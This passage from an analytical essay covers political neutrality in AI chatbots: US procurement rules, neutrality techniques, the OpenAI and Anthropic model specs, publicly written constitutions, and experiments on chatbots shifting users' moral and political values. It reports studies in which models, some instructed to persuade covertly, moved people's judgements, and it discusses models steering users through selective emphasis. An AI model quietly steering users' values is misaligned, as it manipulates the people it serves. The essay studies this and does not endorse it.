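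The second principle mixes two kinds of neutrality. The demand for neutral tools seems to concern a model's answers, while the ban on encoding judgements concerns its developers' intentions. A model that leans because of its training text might violate the first requirement but not the second. The principle also makes a wide exception for judgements that users can readily see. X publishes the prompt behind Grok's "Explain this post", including the guideline that Tsirtsis and colleagues linked to its lean on abortion, so X could argue that the exception covers any judgement in the prompt. If so, the principle would allow the lean even though disclosure had not reduced it.

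In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on purchasing, issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, may also ask about the system prompt, the content filters, any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. OMB mentions one test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics.

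OMB set no pass mark and required no particular test. Vendors show compliance mainly by handing over documents, many of which they would have written anyway. The contracts give agencies some power, because an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach, and under the order the vendor then pays to remove the system. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. Its memo does not bind national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

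Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Developers publish scores for even-handedness, but a buyer who relies on them is trusting the developer's choice of questions.

Other critics object to the standard itself. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls it "an impossible standard" in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan stirs confusion*. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggests the government may want to control what information people can get from AI tools. The order applies only to what agencies buy, but Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics warns that federal purchasing can put pressure on how companies design their products, so the government's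 definition could affect other users too.

The critics' best evidence is the order's wording. The Federal Register text lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Suppose an official asks a model why one group has a lower rate of home ownership than another. Whether the answer mentions systemic racism or leaves it out, some reader could see it as dogma. The truth-seeking principle might even require the model to mention systemic racism, if researchers treat it as a serious explanation.

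A defender can reply that the government only needs a written standard that others can check, even if not everyone accepts its definition of neutrality. An agency could give a model a hundred pairs of opposing requests, such as the best case for a tax cut and the best case for a tax rise, and compare how often it refuses each side, how long its answers are and how many warnings it adds. A vendor who disputed the result could run the same pairs again.

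This reply seems right as far as it goes, but whoever writes the pairs decides which disputes are open. Most people would accept a pair that sets tax cuts against tax rises, but far fewer would accept one that sets the claim that vaccines cause autism against the claim that they don't, because they think the evidence has settled the matter. A defender could accept this and say that an elected government should make that decision in public, but that would be a way to govern the influence rather than eliminate it.

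The defence also depends on the standard staying in writing. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, backed away from it by rewriting its standard AI clause after two rounds of public comments. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the new clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when answering factual questions. GSA also capped what a vendor might pay to remove a rejected system at 25% of the value of the affected order.

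Agencies can already use the clause, and it becomes mandatory on October 19, 2026. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says the changes show how "unworkable" the requirement is, technically and contractually. GSA can't drop the requirement altogether while the executive order stands, and contractors must still supply documents about the principles if the government asks.

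GSA also kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what the last phrase meant and that people could understand it very differently. The phrase may be harder to defend than the wording it replaced. A vendor who fails such a test will struggle to show that the government was wrong.

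The Defense Department has stayed closer to the order. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports on guidance that keeps both principles and makes compliance mandatory. Under the guidance, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may violate the principles, and officials can adapt the contract language to each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to two parts of the government under different standards of neutrality.

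### Declining to answer and declining to use

A developer can prevent a model from giving slanted answers to political questions by having it decline to answer them. During the 2024 elections, Google had its Gemini chatbot decline many election questions and refer users to Google Search. This removed the chatbot's framing of those questions and sent people to a tool many would have used anyway.

One drawback of refusal is that silence can also help one side, as Raz's argument about neutrality suggests. Refusal is also neutral only if the model refuses evenly. The image generator in the executive order's example was biased because it refused to celebrate white people's achievements. A developer also has to decide which questions are political. A question about whom to vote for clearly is, but one about how immigration affects wages could be politics or economics.

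Some buyers may not accept refusals. *GSA's New AI Clause*, published on Mondaq, analyses a March 2026 draft from the US General Services Administration that would have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a vendor's discretionary policies. A policy of staying out of politics might well have counted as discretionary. If so, the government would have required neutral answers while prohibiting refusal, the simplest way to avoid biased ones.

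People also have the more thorough option of not using the system. The argument that some influence is unavoidable applies only to societies that use AI, and it doesn't show that a society has to use it. Even if every possible answer about a school budget favours somebody, it doesn't follow that anyone must ask a chatbot about it. This logic is hard to dispute, and the objections to refusal are practical.

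Olivia Guest and colleagues, in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), want universities to treat rejecting AI in teaching and research as a valid position, and complain that people do not. Companies add chatbots to office software that universities already use, without giving staff or students a say. Guest and colleagues mainly want to protect critical thinking, expertise and academic freedom, rather than to prevent political slant. But a department that rejected AI for their reasons would also keep a chatbot's slant out of its own teaching.

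Refusing an AI system can put people at a disadvantage, and institutions sometimes reverse the decision. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023. Their chancellor dropped the ban that May, arguing that pupils would work in a world where they needed to understand such systems. A school that keeps a ban may spare its pupils some influence but leave them less prepared than others.

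How much a person loses by abstaining from AI depends on the use. A voter who keeps to a search engine probably loses little, since Luettgau and colleagues found that web searches inform voters about as well as chatbots do. A job applicant may lose more if her competitors use AI to polish their letters in seconds. People also have to notice an AI feature before they can refuse it. Many will keep a writing aid that arrives switched on, just as many employees keep a pension that starts automatically. A university could make refusal much easier by keeping such features off until someone asks for them.

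Someone who refuses to use AI will still read text it has edited, such as posts her neighbours asked a model to improve and emails that include a sentence it suggested. She usually can't tell which posts and emails these are. If the edits lean one way, her impression of what her neighbours think may lean that way too, although how much this matters depends on how opinions spread from person to person.

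Defenders of refusal can fairly reply that she has always read things other people wrote under influences she could not see, and that somebody chose to publish each of those posts. Reading them is probably also a weaker form of exposure than asking a chatbot for advice, because she can compare them with what she knows of the neighbour. Her refusal may therefore reduce the influence on her considerably. But to eliminate it, nearly everyone she reads would have to refuse as well, and she can't make that decision for them. Similarly, a school's teachers can keep chatbots out of lessons, but a pupil may still ask one for help with homework, and the publisher may have used one to write the textbook.

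## The case for governing it

Governing an AI system's influence on a society's values can be worthwhile even if the influence can't be eliminated, just as a legal limit on arsenic in drinking water protects people even though no town can remove every trace. Fisher and colleagues follow Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees. They ask developers to approximate neutrality rather than achieve it fully, and each approximation has its own drawbacks.

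The argument for reducing slant works only if people agree on a scale for measuring it, as chemists have for arsenic, and if getting closer to neutral does more good than harm. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides of every dispute might treat the sides of the climate debate more evenly while giving readers a worse idea of the evidence. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call "both-sidesism". So the argument supports reducing a slant only up to some point, which somebody has to choose.

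### Regulate, diversify or disclose

People who accept that some influence will remain can try to regulate it, diversify its sources or disclose it. These approaches rest on different assumptions about what causes the harm.

Regulation is best suited to misconduct. If a company instructs its chatbot to favour a candidate, a law can forbid the instruction and punish the company. Regulation is harder to apply when a chatbot's answers are slanted by accident. A regulator could limit the slant whatever its cause, but would then have to measure it.

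A teacher who leans one way affects a few classes, while a popular chatbot with the same lean may reach millions of people. One response is to have many chatbots with different leans, so that no single one shapes the values of a whole society. But having more companies wouldn't necessarily produce more viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias, and companies that train on similar text may keep producing similar models.

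Disclosure keeps a system's slant from being hidden, but it relies on readers to allow for the slant or choose another system. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still influence people who know about its bias.

All three responses would apply if a company secretly gave the most popular chatbot a slant. If the slant were accidental, public and common to every chatbot, none of these responses would work well without a standard for the chatbots' answers.

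### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems people use. In their notation, M is a system, x is a user's question, and M(x) is the system's output.

They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness between viewpoints, and the user's control over the information she gets. The last column shows where they think each technique falls short.

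| Level | Technique | Definition | In words | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The system gives no answer | Usefulness, control |
| Output | Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The response differs in meaning from a direct answer, y*, by more than k | Clarity, control |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The system gives all m reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
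| Output | Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | The system gives an answer with slant i and a description of that slant, b(i) | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | M(x ∣ K) ≈ M(x ∣ L) | The answer stays about the same when background information about the user or topic changes from K to L | Control |
| System | Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | A user with slant j gets a system with slant j | Safety, fairness |
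| System | System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | A system with slant i comes with a description of that slant, B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | The answers of n systems vary by more than k | Safety, clarity |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. No technique does well on everything, and some of the definitions permit answers that few people would call neutral.

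Uniform neutrality faces the fewest objections. It requires, for example, that someone who asks where to register to vote gets an equally informative answer whether they are in a liberal or a conservative state. But if K and L describe only the user, a chatbot that urges everyone to vote for the same party satisfies the formula, because the formula compares the system's answers with each other rather than with an outside standard.

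Reflective neutrality means nearly the opposite, a system that is conservative with conservatives and liberal with liberals. This makes some sense if the baseline is what the user already thinks, because a system that agrees with her gives her little reason to change sides. But Fisher and colleagues point out that it may also make her more certain and keep opposing views away from her. A developer can't give everyone the same answer and also match each person's politics, so people who demand "neutrality" need to say which kind they mean.

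Neutrality through diversity relies on the marketplace of ideas, in which people compare competing views and the best ones win. However, its measure of diversity, variance, shows how spread out the answers are, not where they are centred. Suppose five chatbots recommend giving schools 26%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 34% of a budget. The variance is 8, and it stays 8 if every chatbot raises its figure by five percentage points, even though all five would then recommend more than 30%. The formula also ignores how many people use each system, so a society in which nearly everyone used the same chatbot could still count as diverse.

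To make AI systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It could show a model's lean on economic and social issues separately, and describe its training data and the people who rated and tested it. They want different labels for different countries and languages, since a model's lean may vary between them.

### Four answers to one question

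OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes an example in which a user asks, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" A chatbot could respond with any of the four output techniques:

- Refusal: "I can't discuss tax policy."
- Avoidance: "A tax is progressive if people with higher incomes pay a higher rate."
- Reasonable pluralism: "Supporters say that higher taxes on the wealthy would fund public services and share the burden more fairly. Opponents say that they would discourage investment and drive money abroad. Others would rather close loopholes than raise rates."
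- Output transparency: "Yes, because wealthy people can afford to contribute more. This answer puts equality ahead of economic growth, and someone with the opposite priority might disagree."

The refusal is even-handed if the chatbot also refuses to discuss tax cuts, but the user learns nothing. The avoidant answer teaches her a definition, though "progressive" may sound like praise to someone who doesn't know the technical meaning. The pluralist answer tells her the most about the debate, but it leaves out people who would abolish income tax. Only in the transparent answer does the chatbot take a side, and it says so. But its description of its slant is open to dispute, because some supporters of higher taxes think the taxes would help growth.

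OpenAI's recommended answer to this question is pluralist, giving the case for higher taxes and then the case against. It states directly that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, but attributes to opponents the claim that they could discourage investment. But the opponents' case comes last, apart from a closing sentence. Readers could find a slight lean in either direction, but much less than in an answer that argued for one side.

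Fisher and colleagues offer a flowchart for choosing between the techniques. The choice depends on whether the user wants facts or opinions, whether she has asked for a particular viewpoint, whether people commonly debate the issue, and whether a balanced overview is feasible. The question about taxes leads to reasonable pluralism, while a request for an answer from a Republican's perspective leads to output transparency. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the chatbot should avoid answering directly.

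A flowchart is easy to inspect, but its designers decide which issues count as debated. Developers could instead train the model on users' choices between responses. Fisher and colleagues expect this method to adapt better to unusual questions, but it favours majorities and is harder to interpret.

### What two companies have decided

Anthropic and OpenAI have already made many of these decisions in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI last announced changes to its Model Spec on August 18, 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, and "a few other small changes", but mention none to the rules on political questions, which the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec sets out at length.

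Both companies want balanced answers by default. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should try to present several perspectives. OpenAI wants its models to give context on moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a topic has several sides, the models should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

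Both standards leave the hardest cases open. Many people may accept a claim with little evidence, and OpenAI's rule doesn't specify how to weigh acceptance against evidence. Anthropic's standard depends on whether a consensus exists, which varies by country. For example, the death penalty is nearly settled in some countries and divides voters in others.

Neither company wants its model to avoid controversy by giving useless answers. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", which resembles the argument that silence is never neutral. Askell and colleagues consider it a failure of honesty to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy, although Claude may keep its opinions to itself.

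Both companies also want users to think for themselves. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares a good model to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own decisions. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists selective emphasis and omission among the ways a model might do this. The rule comes close to banning value injection, but it depends on the model having an agenda, so it may not cover an accidental bias.

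Askell and colleagues want Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but they accept some reliance. People reasonably trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking everything themselves. They think people's trust should depend on whether the source deserves it.

The companies differ more on society as a whole. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect, and they want to avoid "a homogenization of views". But they also hope Claude will help people "be smarter and saner", which is an influence they want it to have. OpenAI describes the goal of an AI assistant as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because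 that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic comes closer to openly accepting influence. Askell and colleagues concede that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral", and they aim for value judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. OpenAI's aim of not shaping people is harder to keep to, because it has to decide particular cases in its examples. When a user in one example asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves an enthusiastic yes and rejects an answer that dwells on the nation's history and marginalised communities. Most people who ask this probably want the first answer, but the choice still reflects a view about how much criticism belongs in a reply about patriotism.

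Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets companies that build on its models turn off balanced answers for purposes such as debate practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI does not let other companies' customisations bias answers this way where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT.

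Company staff make the final decisions about these documents. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of people have written parts of it, but a group from several departments approves the updates. Anthropic supplements its constitution with narrower guidelines, some of which it may not publish widely. Shany objects that the sources of these guidelines are unclear. He considers the constitution's release a step in the right direction, but he also asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers examining the company. According to an article in Lawfare, it is unclear for now what the constitution means for the average user.

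### Asking the public

Members of the public could write the principles instead. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with Anthropic's training method, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. *C3AI* (2025) summarises the procedure:

1. The researchers asked the public for guidelines on how AI should behave, using a voting system.
2. They selected guidelines based on the votes.
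3. They grouped these by hand and rewrote them as principles, which became the constitution.
4. They trained a model on the constitution and evaluated it.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. This is good evidence that a company can use principles from the public without making its model worse, but weaker evidence that the public's values influenced the model's answers. *C3AI* points out that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any specific principle. A model could do well on general tests while ignoring the principle that mattered most to the people who voted.

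Huang and colleagues report that four researchers turned the public's contributions into the final constitution. This kind of editing can change what the contributions mean. If some people want AI to respect every religion and others want it to avoid promoting religion, an editor who combines the two statements has to decide whether a chatbot may write a sermon.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises another objection, that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". Suppose that 55% of participants take the same side on 20 disputed issues and the other 45% take the opposite side on all of them. Under a simple majority vote, the larger group would win all 20 principles, although a proportional share would be 11. If the organisers instead accepted only principles that both groups support, they would reject all 20, and the model's answers on those issues would again depend on the developer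 and the training text.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's will with expert knowledge. This could help where people know what they want but not how to get it. Most people want a chatbot to respond safely to someone in a mental health crisis, for example, but few know what a safe response would contain. The experts would then have some power over what the public's wishes mean in practice.

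OpenAI has its own public feedback programme, called "collective alignment". OpenAI reports that it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to feedback forms, published critiques and deliberate efforts to gather "democratic inputs". But its staff still approve every update. In the terms Coyne uses for human raters, the public gives OpenAI evidence about what people want but has no authority over the result.

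### Who gets the power

Any rule about slant gives somebody the power to define slant. Koenig and Rone (2026) observe that values often enter AI systems unintentionally, but that governments and businesses also shape them deliberately, which causes tensions within and between societies. Fisher and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse their proposed label. The government could require companies to show how strongly each model supports the current leader. Companies that wanted its favour would then have a reason to raise the score.

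An accidental slant may be less dangerous than a managed one. A slant that comes from training text doesn't necessarily favor anyone in power, but people who can adjust a model's slant can use it to win the next election.

Supporters of governance can reply that people at AI companies already have this control. Someone at X chose the guideline behind Grok's "Explain this post" feature, and OpenAI's staff decide what belongs in a balanced answer about taxes. If governments leave these companies alone, the companies still make the decisions instead of users, but with less outside scrutiny.

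A society can also divide the power by having one group write a standard and another test models against it. Fisher and colleagues suggest that civil society organisations could run the labels. These organisations would be more independent of governments, but they have little money and usually can't force companies to cooperate.

Askell and colleagues try to build a check into the model by instructing Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic both writes this instruction and trains the model that is supposed to follow it, so outsiders need a way to test whether it works.

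The objection about control is stronger against some measures than others. A government gains little power over what chatbots tell people by making companies publish their system prompts and test results, but it gains much more by setting the permitted slant.

### When a permitted slant becomes normal

A permitted influence could also become permanent. Suppose a regulator measures support for a policy on a 100-point scale and requires a chatbot's answers to stay within 5 points of average public opinion. The public averages 50 and the chatbot 60, so the chatbot fails. If its users then move towards its position until the public averages 56, the gap shrinks to 4 points. The chatbot now passes without having changed its answers, because it has influenced the public.

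The regulator could prevent this by measuring chatbots against public opinion in a fixed year. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, as many did about same-sex marriage, and a chatbot that reflected their new views would fail the test. Either baseline could therefore contribute to value lock-in, a state in which a society's present values become very hard to revise. Public votes on a constitution have a similar problem if the voters formed their opinions with help from earlier models.

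One reply is that people can revise rules. OMB's guidance on neutral AI expires in December 2027 unless officials renew it, and the public can vote on principles again. OpenAI updates the Model Spec regularly, and Askell and colleagues treat ethics as an open subject in which today's ideals need refinement. But frequent revision is not enough if the same company makes every change, or if everyone involved relies on the same models for advice. Regulators could also compare the opinions of people who use chatbots heavily with those of people who rarely do, although the groups may also differ in age, education and other factors that affect their opinions.

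The influence could also become permanent if it were left ungoverned. An unregulated chatbot could move the public from 50 to 56 just as easily, and its effect would be much harder to discover if nobody had measured public opinion and the chatbot's answers beforehand.

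## Do people take on the values of the systems they use?

A slanted chatbot can shift a society's values only if its users change their minds, which is often hard to achieve. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American political campaigns. Their best estimate is that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom people vote for in general elections. They also ran nine experiments of their own, in which the average effect was again zero.

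Researchers found that campaigns persuaded voters only in unusual circumstances. One was when a candidate held very unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. Experiments on chatbots also usually measure people's views straight after a conversation, so they may pick up changes that don't last.

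Sceptics can add that people in experiments often guess what the researchers want and go along with it. Someone who has just heard five minutes of arguments that an act is wrong may give it a worse rating out of politeness. There is also reason to expect people to resist AI in particular, because they tend to distrust advice from algorithms and expect moral advice to come from someone who has feelings. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists these reasons before reporting large effects.

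However, voters are hard to persuade in a general election because they already know the parties and hear from both sides. According to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, Kalla and Broockman had also found large and lasting effects from door-to-door conversations about LGBTQ rights. A chatbot is more like a door-to-door canvasser than a campaign leaflet, since it responds to what a person tells it. People also ask chatbots about issues they're undecided about.

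Much of the evidence that AI changes minds comes from models that researchers instructed to favour one side. This is good evidence of what a company or government could deliberately do with a chatbot. But the structural claim is that people absorb values from systems that nobody has told to persuade them. There is much less evidence from models used in the ordinary way, which that claim requires.

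### Models with instructions to persuade

On politics, some of the main evidence against the sceptics comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites it as showing that messages from language models persuaded large numbers of people and that the effect lasted. But people can change their opinion on a policy without changing their values.

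Lyu and colleagues tried to change people's moral judgments. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason as a deontologist, who believes some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and another to reason as a utilitarian, who believes the right act is the one with the best overall results. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

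The researchers scored the answers with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a greater good, so the two schools disagree. In the other ten, a similar act would not do enough good to justify the harm, so both schools reject it. If a person rejects a share p₁ of the acts where the schools disagree and p₂ of the acts where they agree, her utilitarian score U and deontological score D are

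U = p₂ − p₁

D = p₁ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 6 of the 10 acts that would produce a greater good and 9 of the 10 that wouldn't has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

After the discussions, the people who had talked with the deontological model scored higher on D than the other group (d = 0.90), and the people who had talked with the utilitarian model scored higher on U (d = 0.98). The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the effect sizes were still 0.53 for D and 0.73 for U.

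These effects are large, and politeness is a weaker explanation for the later ones because people were answering alone by then. But the 20 dilemmas were the same. Suppose the utilitarian model persuaded the person in the example to accept two more of the harmful acts that produce a greater good, and she remembered her new verdicts. She would now reject 4 of those 10, and her U would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. We couldn't tell from her score whether she had become more utilitarian or had only changed her mind about two cases.

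A second experiment with 274 Americans provides some evidence of a wider change. Compared with a control group that judged the dilemmas without any AI, people who talked with the deontological model scored higher on D (d = 0.77), and people who talked with the utilitarian model scored higher on U (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 proposed local policies on matters such as abortion, vaccination, gun ownership and the death penalty. The models had no instructions to discuss these policies.

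Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological model, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The policies included both greater freedom of abortion and the death penalty, so this wasn't a shift to the left or the right. The researchers suggest that people who worry more about doing wrong prefer to leave existing policies alone. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model, perhaps because people who care about results still disagree about what the results will be.

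The estimated indirect effect for each policy is a × b, where a is the model's effect on people's deontological scores and b is how strongly those scores go with support for the policy. Random assignment makes the estimate of a trustworthy, but not the estimate of b. For example, religious people may have higher deontological scores and oppose abortion for separate reasons. Raising someone's score would then change their vote less than the estimate implies. An indirect effect can also exist when the total effect is close to zero, because the model may affect votes in other ways that offset it.

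Both of these models argued for a moral theory. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to value injection, because it varied only how a chatbot framed the matter. Its 336 participants decided whether to alter American defence spending, with help from either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the choice in terms of particular values. Those who used the framed chatbots changed their budgets significantly compared with those who used the neutral one.

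Some participants whose values clashed with the chatbot's framing became firmer in their original preference. A slanted chatbot can therefore push people away from its view as well as toward it, and users who notice that it doesn't share their outlook may be partly protected. The experiment covered only one policy, and participants could have changed their budgets without changing their values. Still, it weakens the objection that a chatbot has to argue or mislead to have an effect.

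### Ruling out a statistical illusion

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim than its experiment can support. The researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral eight incidents were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one incident, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the incident again. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight incidents again.

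In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the incident and tried to move the participant's rating without revealing that aim. It raised reasons for leniency if she had rated the incident above 5, and reasons for severity if she had rated it below 5. In the other four, it chatted about subjects unrelated to morality, such as whether she preferred dogs or cats.

The researchers compared both directions of persuasion in 26 people. Their low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Their high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Over the two weeks, the gap between the high and low ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3.

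Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern without any persuasion. An unusually high rating is often partly due to chance, such as a bad mood, so the same person's next rating tends to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Because this chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, persuasion and regression would move the ratings in the same direction. The ratings in the control conversations stayed at about 5.4 on average, but this doesn't rule out regression, since falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones would cancel out.

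Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into high and low. Immediately after the conversation, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to move had changed, but neither set of control ratings had changed significantly. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly too, although nobody had argued against them.

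Ratings in the persuasion condition held steady over those two weeks, so the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were moving toward them, the chatbot's effect relative to the control was shrinking, and some of the difference between people's first and last ratings would have appeared without it. The claim that the effect grew stronger with time has even less support, because the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

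Because the control conversations avoided morality, the comparison also can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about an incident for five minutes. Anyone who reconsiders an extreme rating may think of reasons against it. A better control would have been a conversation about the same incident with a chatbot that wasn't instructed to change the rating.

It is also doubtful that the experiment affected the "moral values" named in the paper's title. The researchers deliberately chose incidents that people in a pilot study had judged moderately immoral, with moderate confidence. They also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the overall effect on those answers had disappeared after two weeks. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate judgement and that the chatbot's instructions did not mention it. That may be right, but a change in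 someone's values ought to affect more than the one rating a chatbot was trying to change.

### A model that was told not to advise

Rahman and colleagues came much closer to testing the structural claim. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one, the poster had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner preferred to stay. The other two also set a person's own interests against obligations to others.

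All participants wrote about the first dilemma on their own. Before writing about the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Everyone then wrote about the third dilemma without AI.

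After each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people and rated how much they resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating, so that someone who gave high ratings to everything would not appear to hold every value strongly. They then calculated

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (achievement and power), C is conservation (including security and tradition), and T is self-transcendence (including concern for others). Each is weighted by its number of descriptions. A score of zero means that personal and social values have equal weight.

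All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, the three groups that had talked with a model had moved to the personal side. Personal focus rose 0.43 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group (d = 0.51), 0.38 points more in the Claude group (d = 0.46) and 0.31 points more in the Gemini group (d = 0.37). By the end of the third task, the differences from the control group had fallen to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

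Demand effects are an unlikely explanation. The participants thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, so they would have had to guess both that it measured values and which way their values were supposed to move. Their ratings for self-enhancement rose, while their ratings for self-transcendence changed little in absolute terms. Self-transcendence therefore had less relative weight, but the participants did not become less concerned about other people.

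The shift faded more slowly when measured against the groups' own earlier scores than against the control group. Between the second and third tasks, the three groups' scores fell by about 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score rose by 0.11. The control group's rise therefore accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing between them. Its score may have risen because participants kept answering similar questions or because of the AI text they had read, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

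The experiment can't measure the total effect of using AI because the control group also read AI text. Measuring it would require a comparison group that used no AI. If reading the text alone raised people's personal focus, the total effect of talking with a model was larger than the reported effect, and if it lowered their personal focus, the total effect was smaller.

The conversations also took people about four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think may account for some of the shift. People might have shifted the same way after discussing the dilemma with a friend. However, Rahman and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately biased writing assistants in which interactive suggestions changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text, which makes it more plausible that the interaction itself matters.

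### Whether the values came from the model

Rahman and colleagues suspect that people took on the models' own values. Their reason is that earlier research has found that commercial models favour the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which put relatively more weight on personal achievement and autonomy. The three models also moved people in similar directions, possibly because they had learnt from similar text.

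This explanation fits the result, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because the researchers measured how people's values changed and not which values the models emphasised. People's advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But this borrowing did not predict whose values shifted, which counts slightly against the idea that people picked up their new priorities from the model's words.

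The experiment also did not establish that the shift changed anyone's advice in a particular direction, because Rahman and colleagues did not score whether participants told the writer to take the job or stay with the partner. They compared how similar the pieces of advice were to each other and found no sign that people who had used the same model wrote more alike. A shared shift might not show up in that comparison, since people can move in the same direction and still disagree as much as before.

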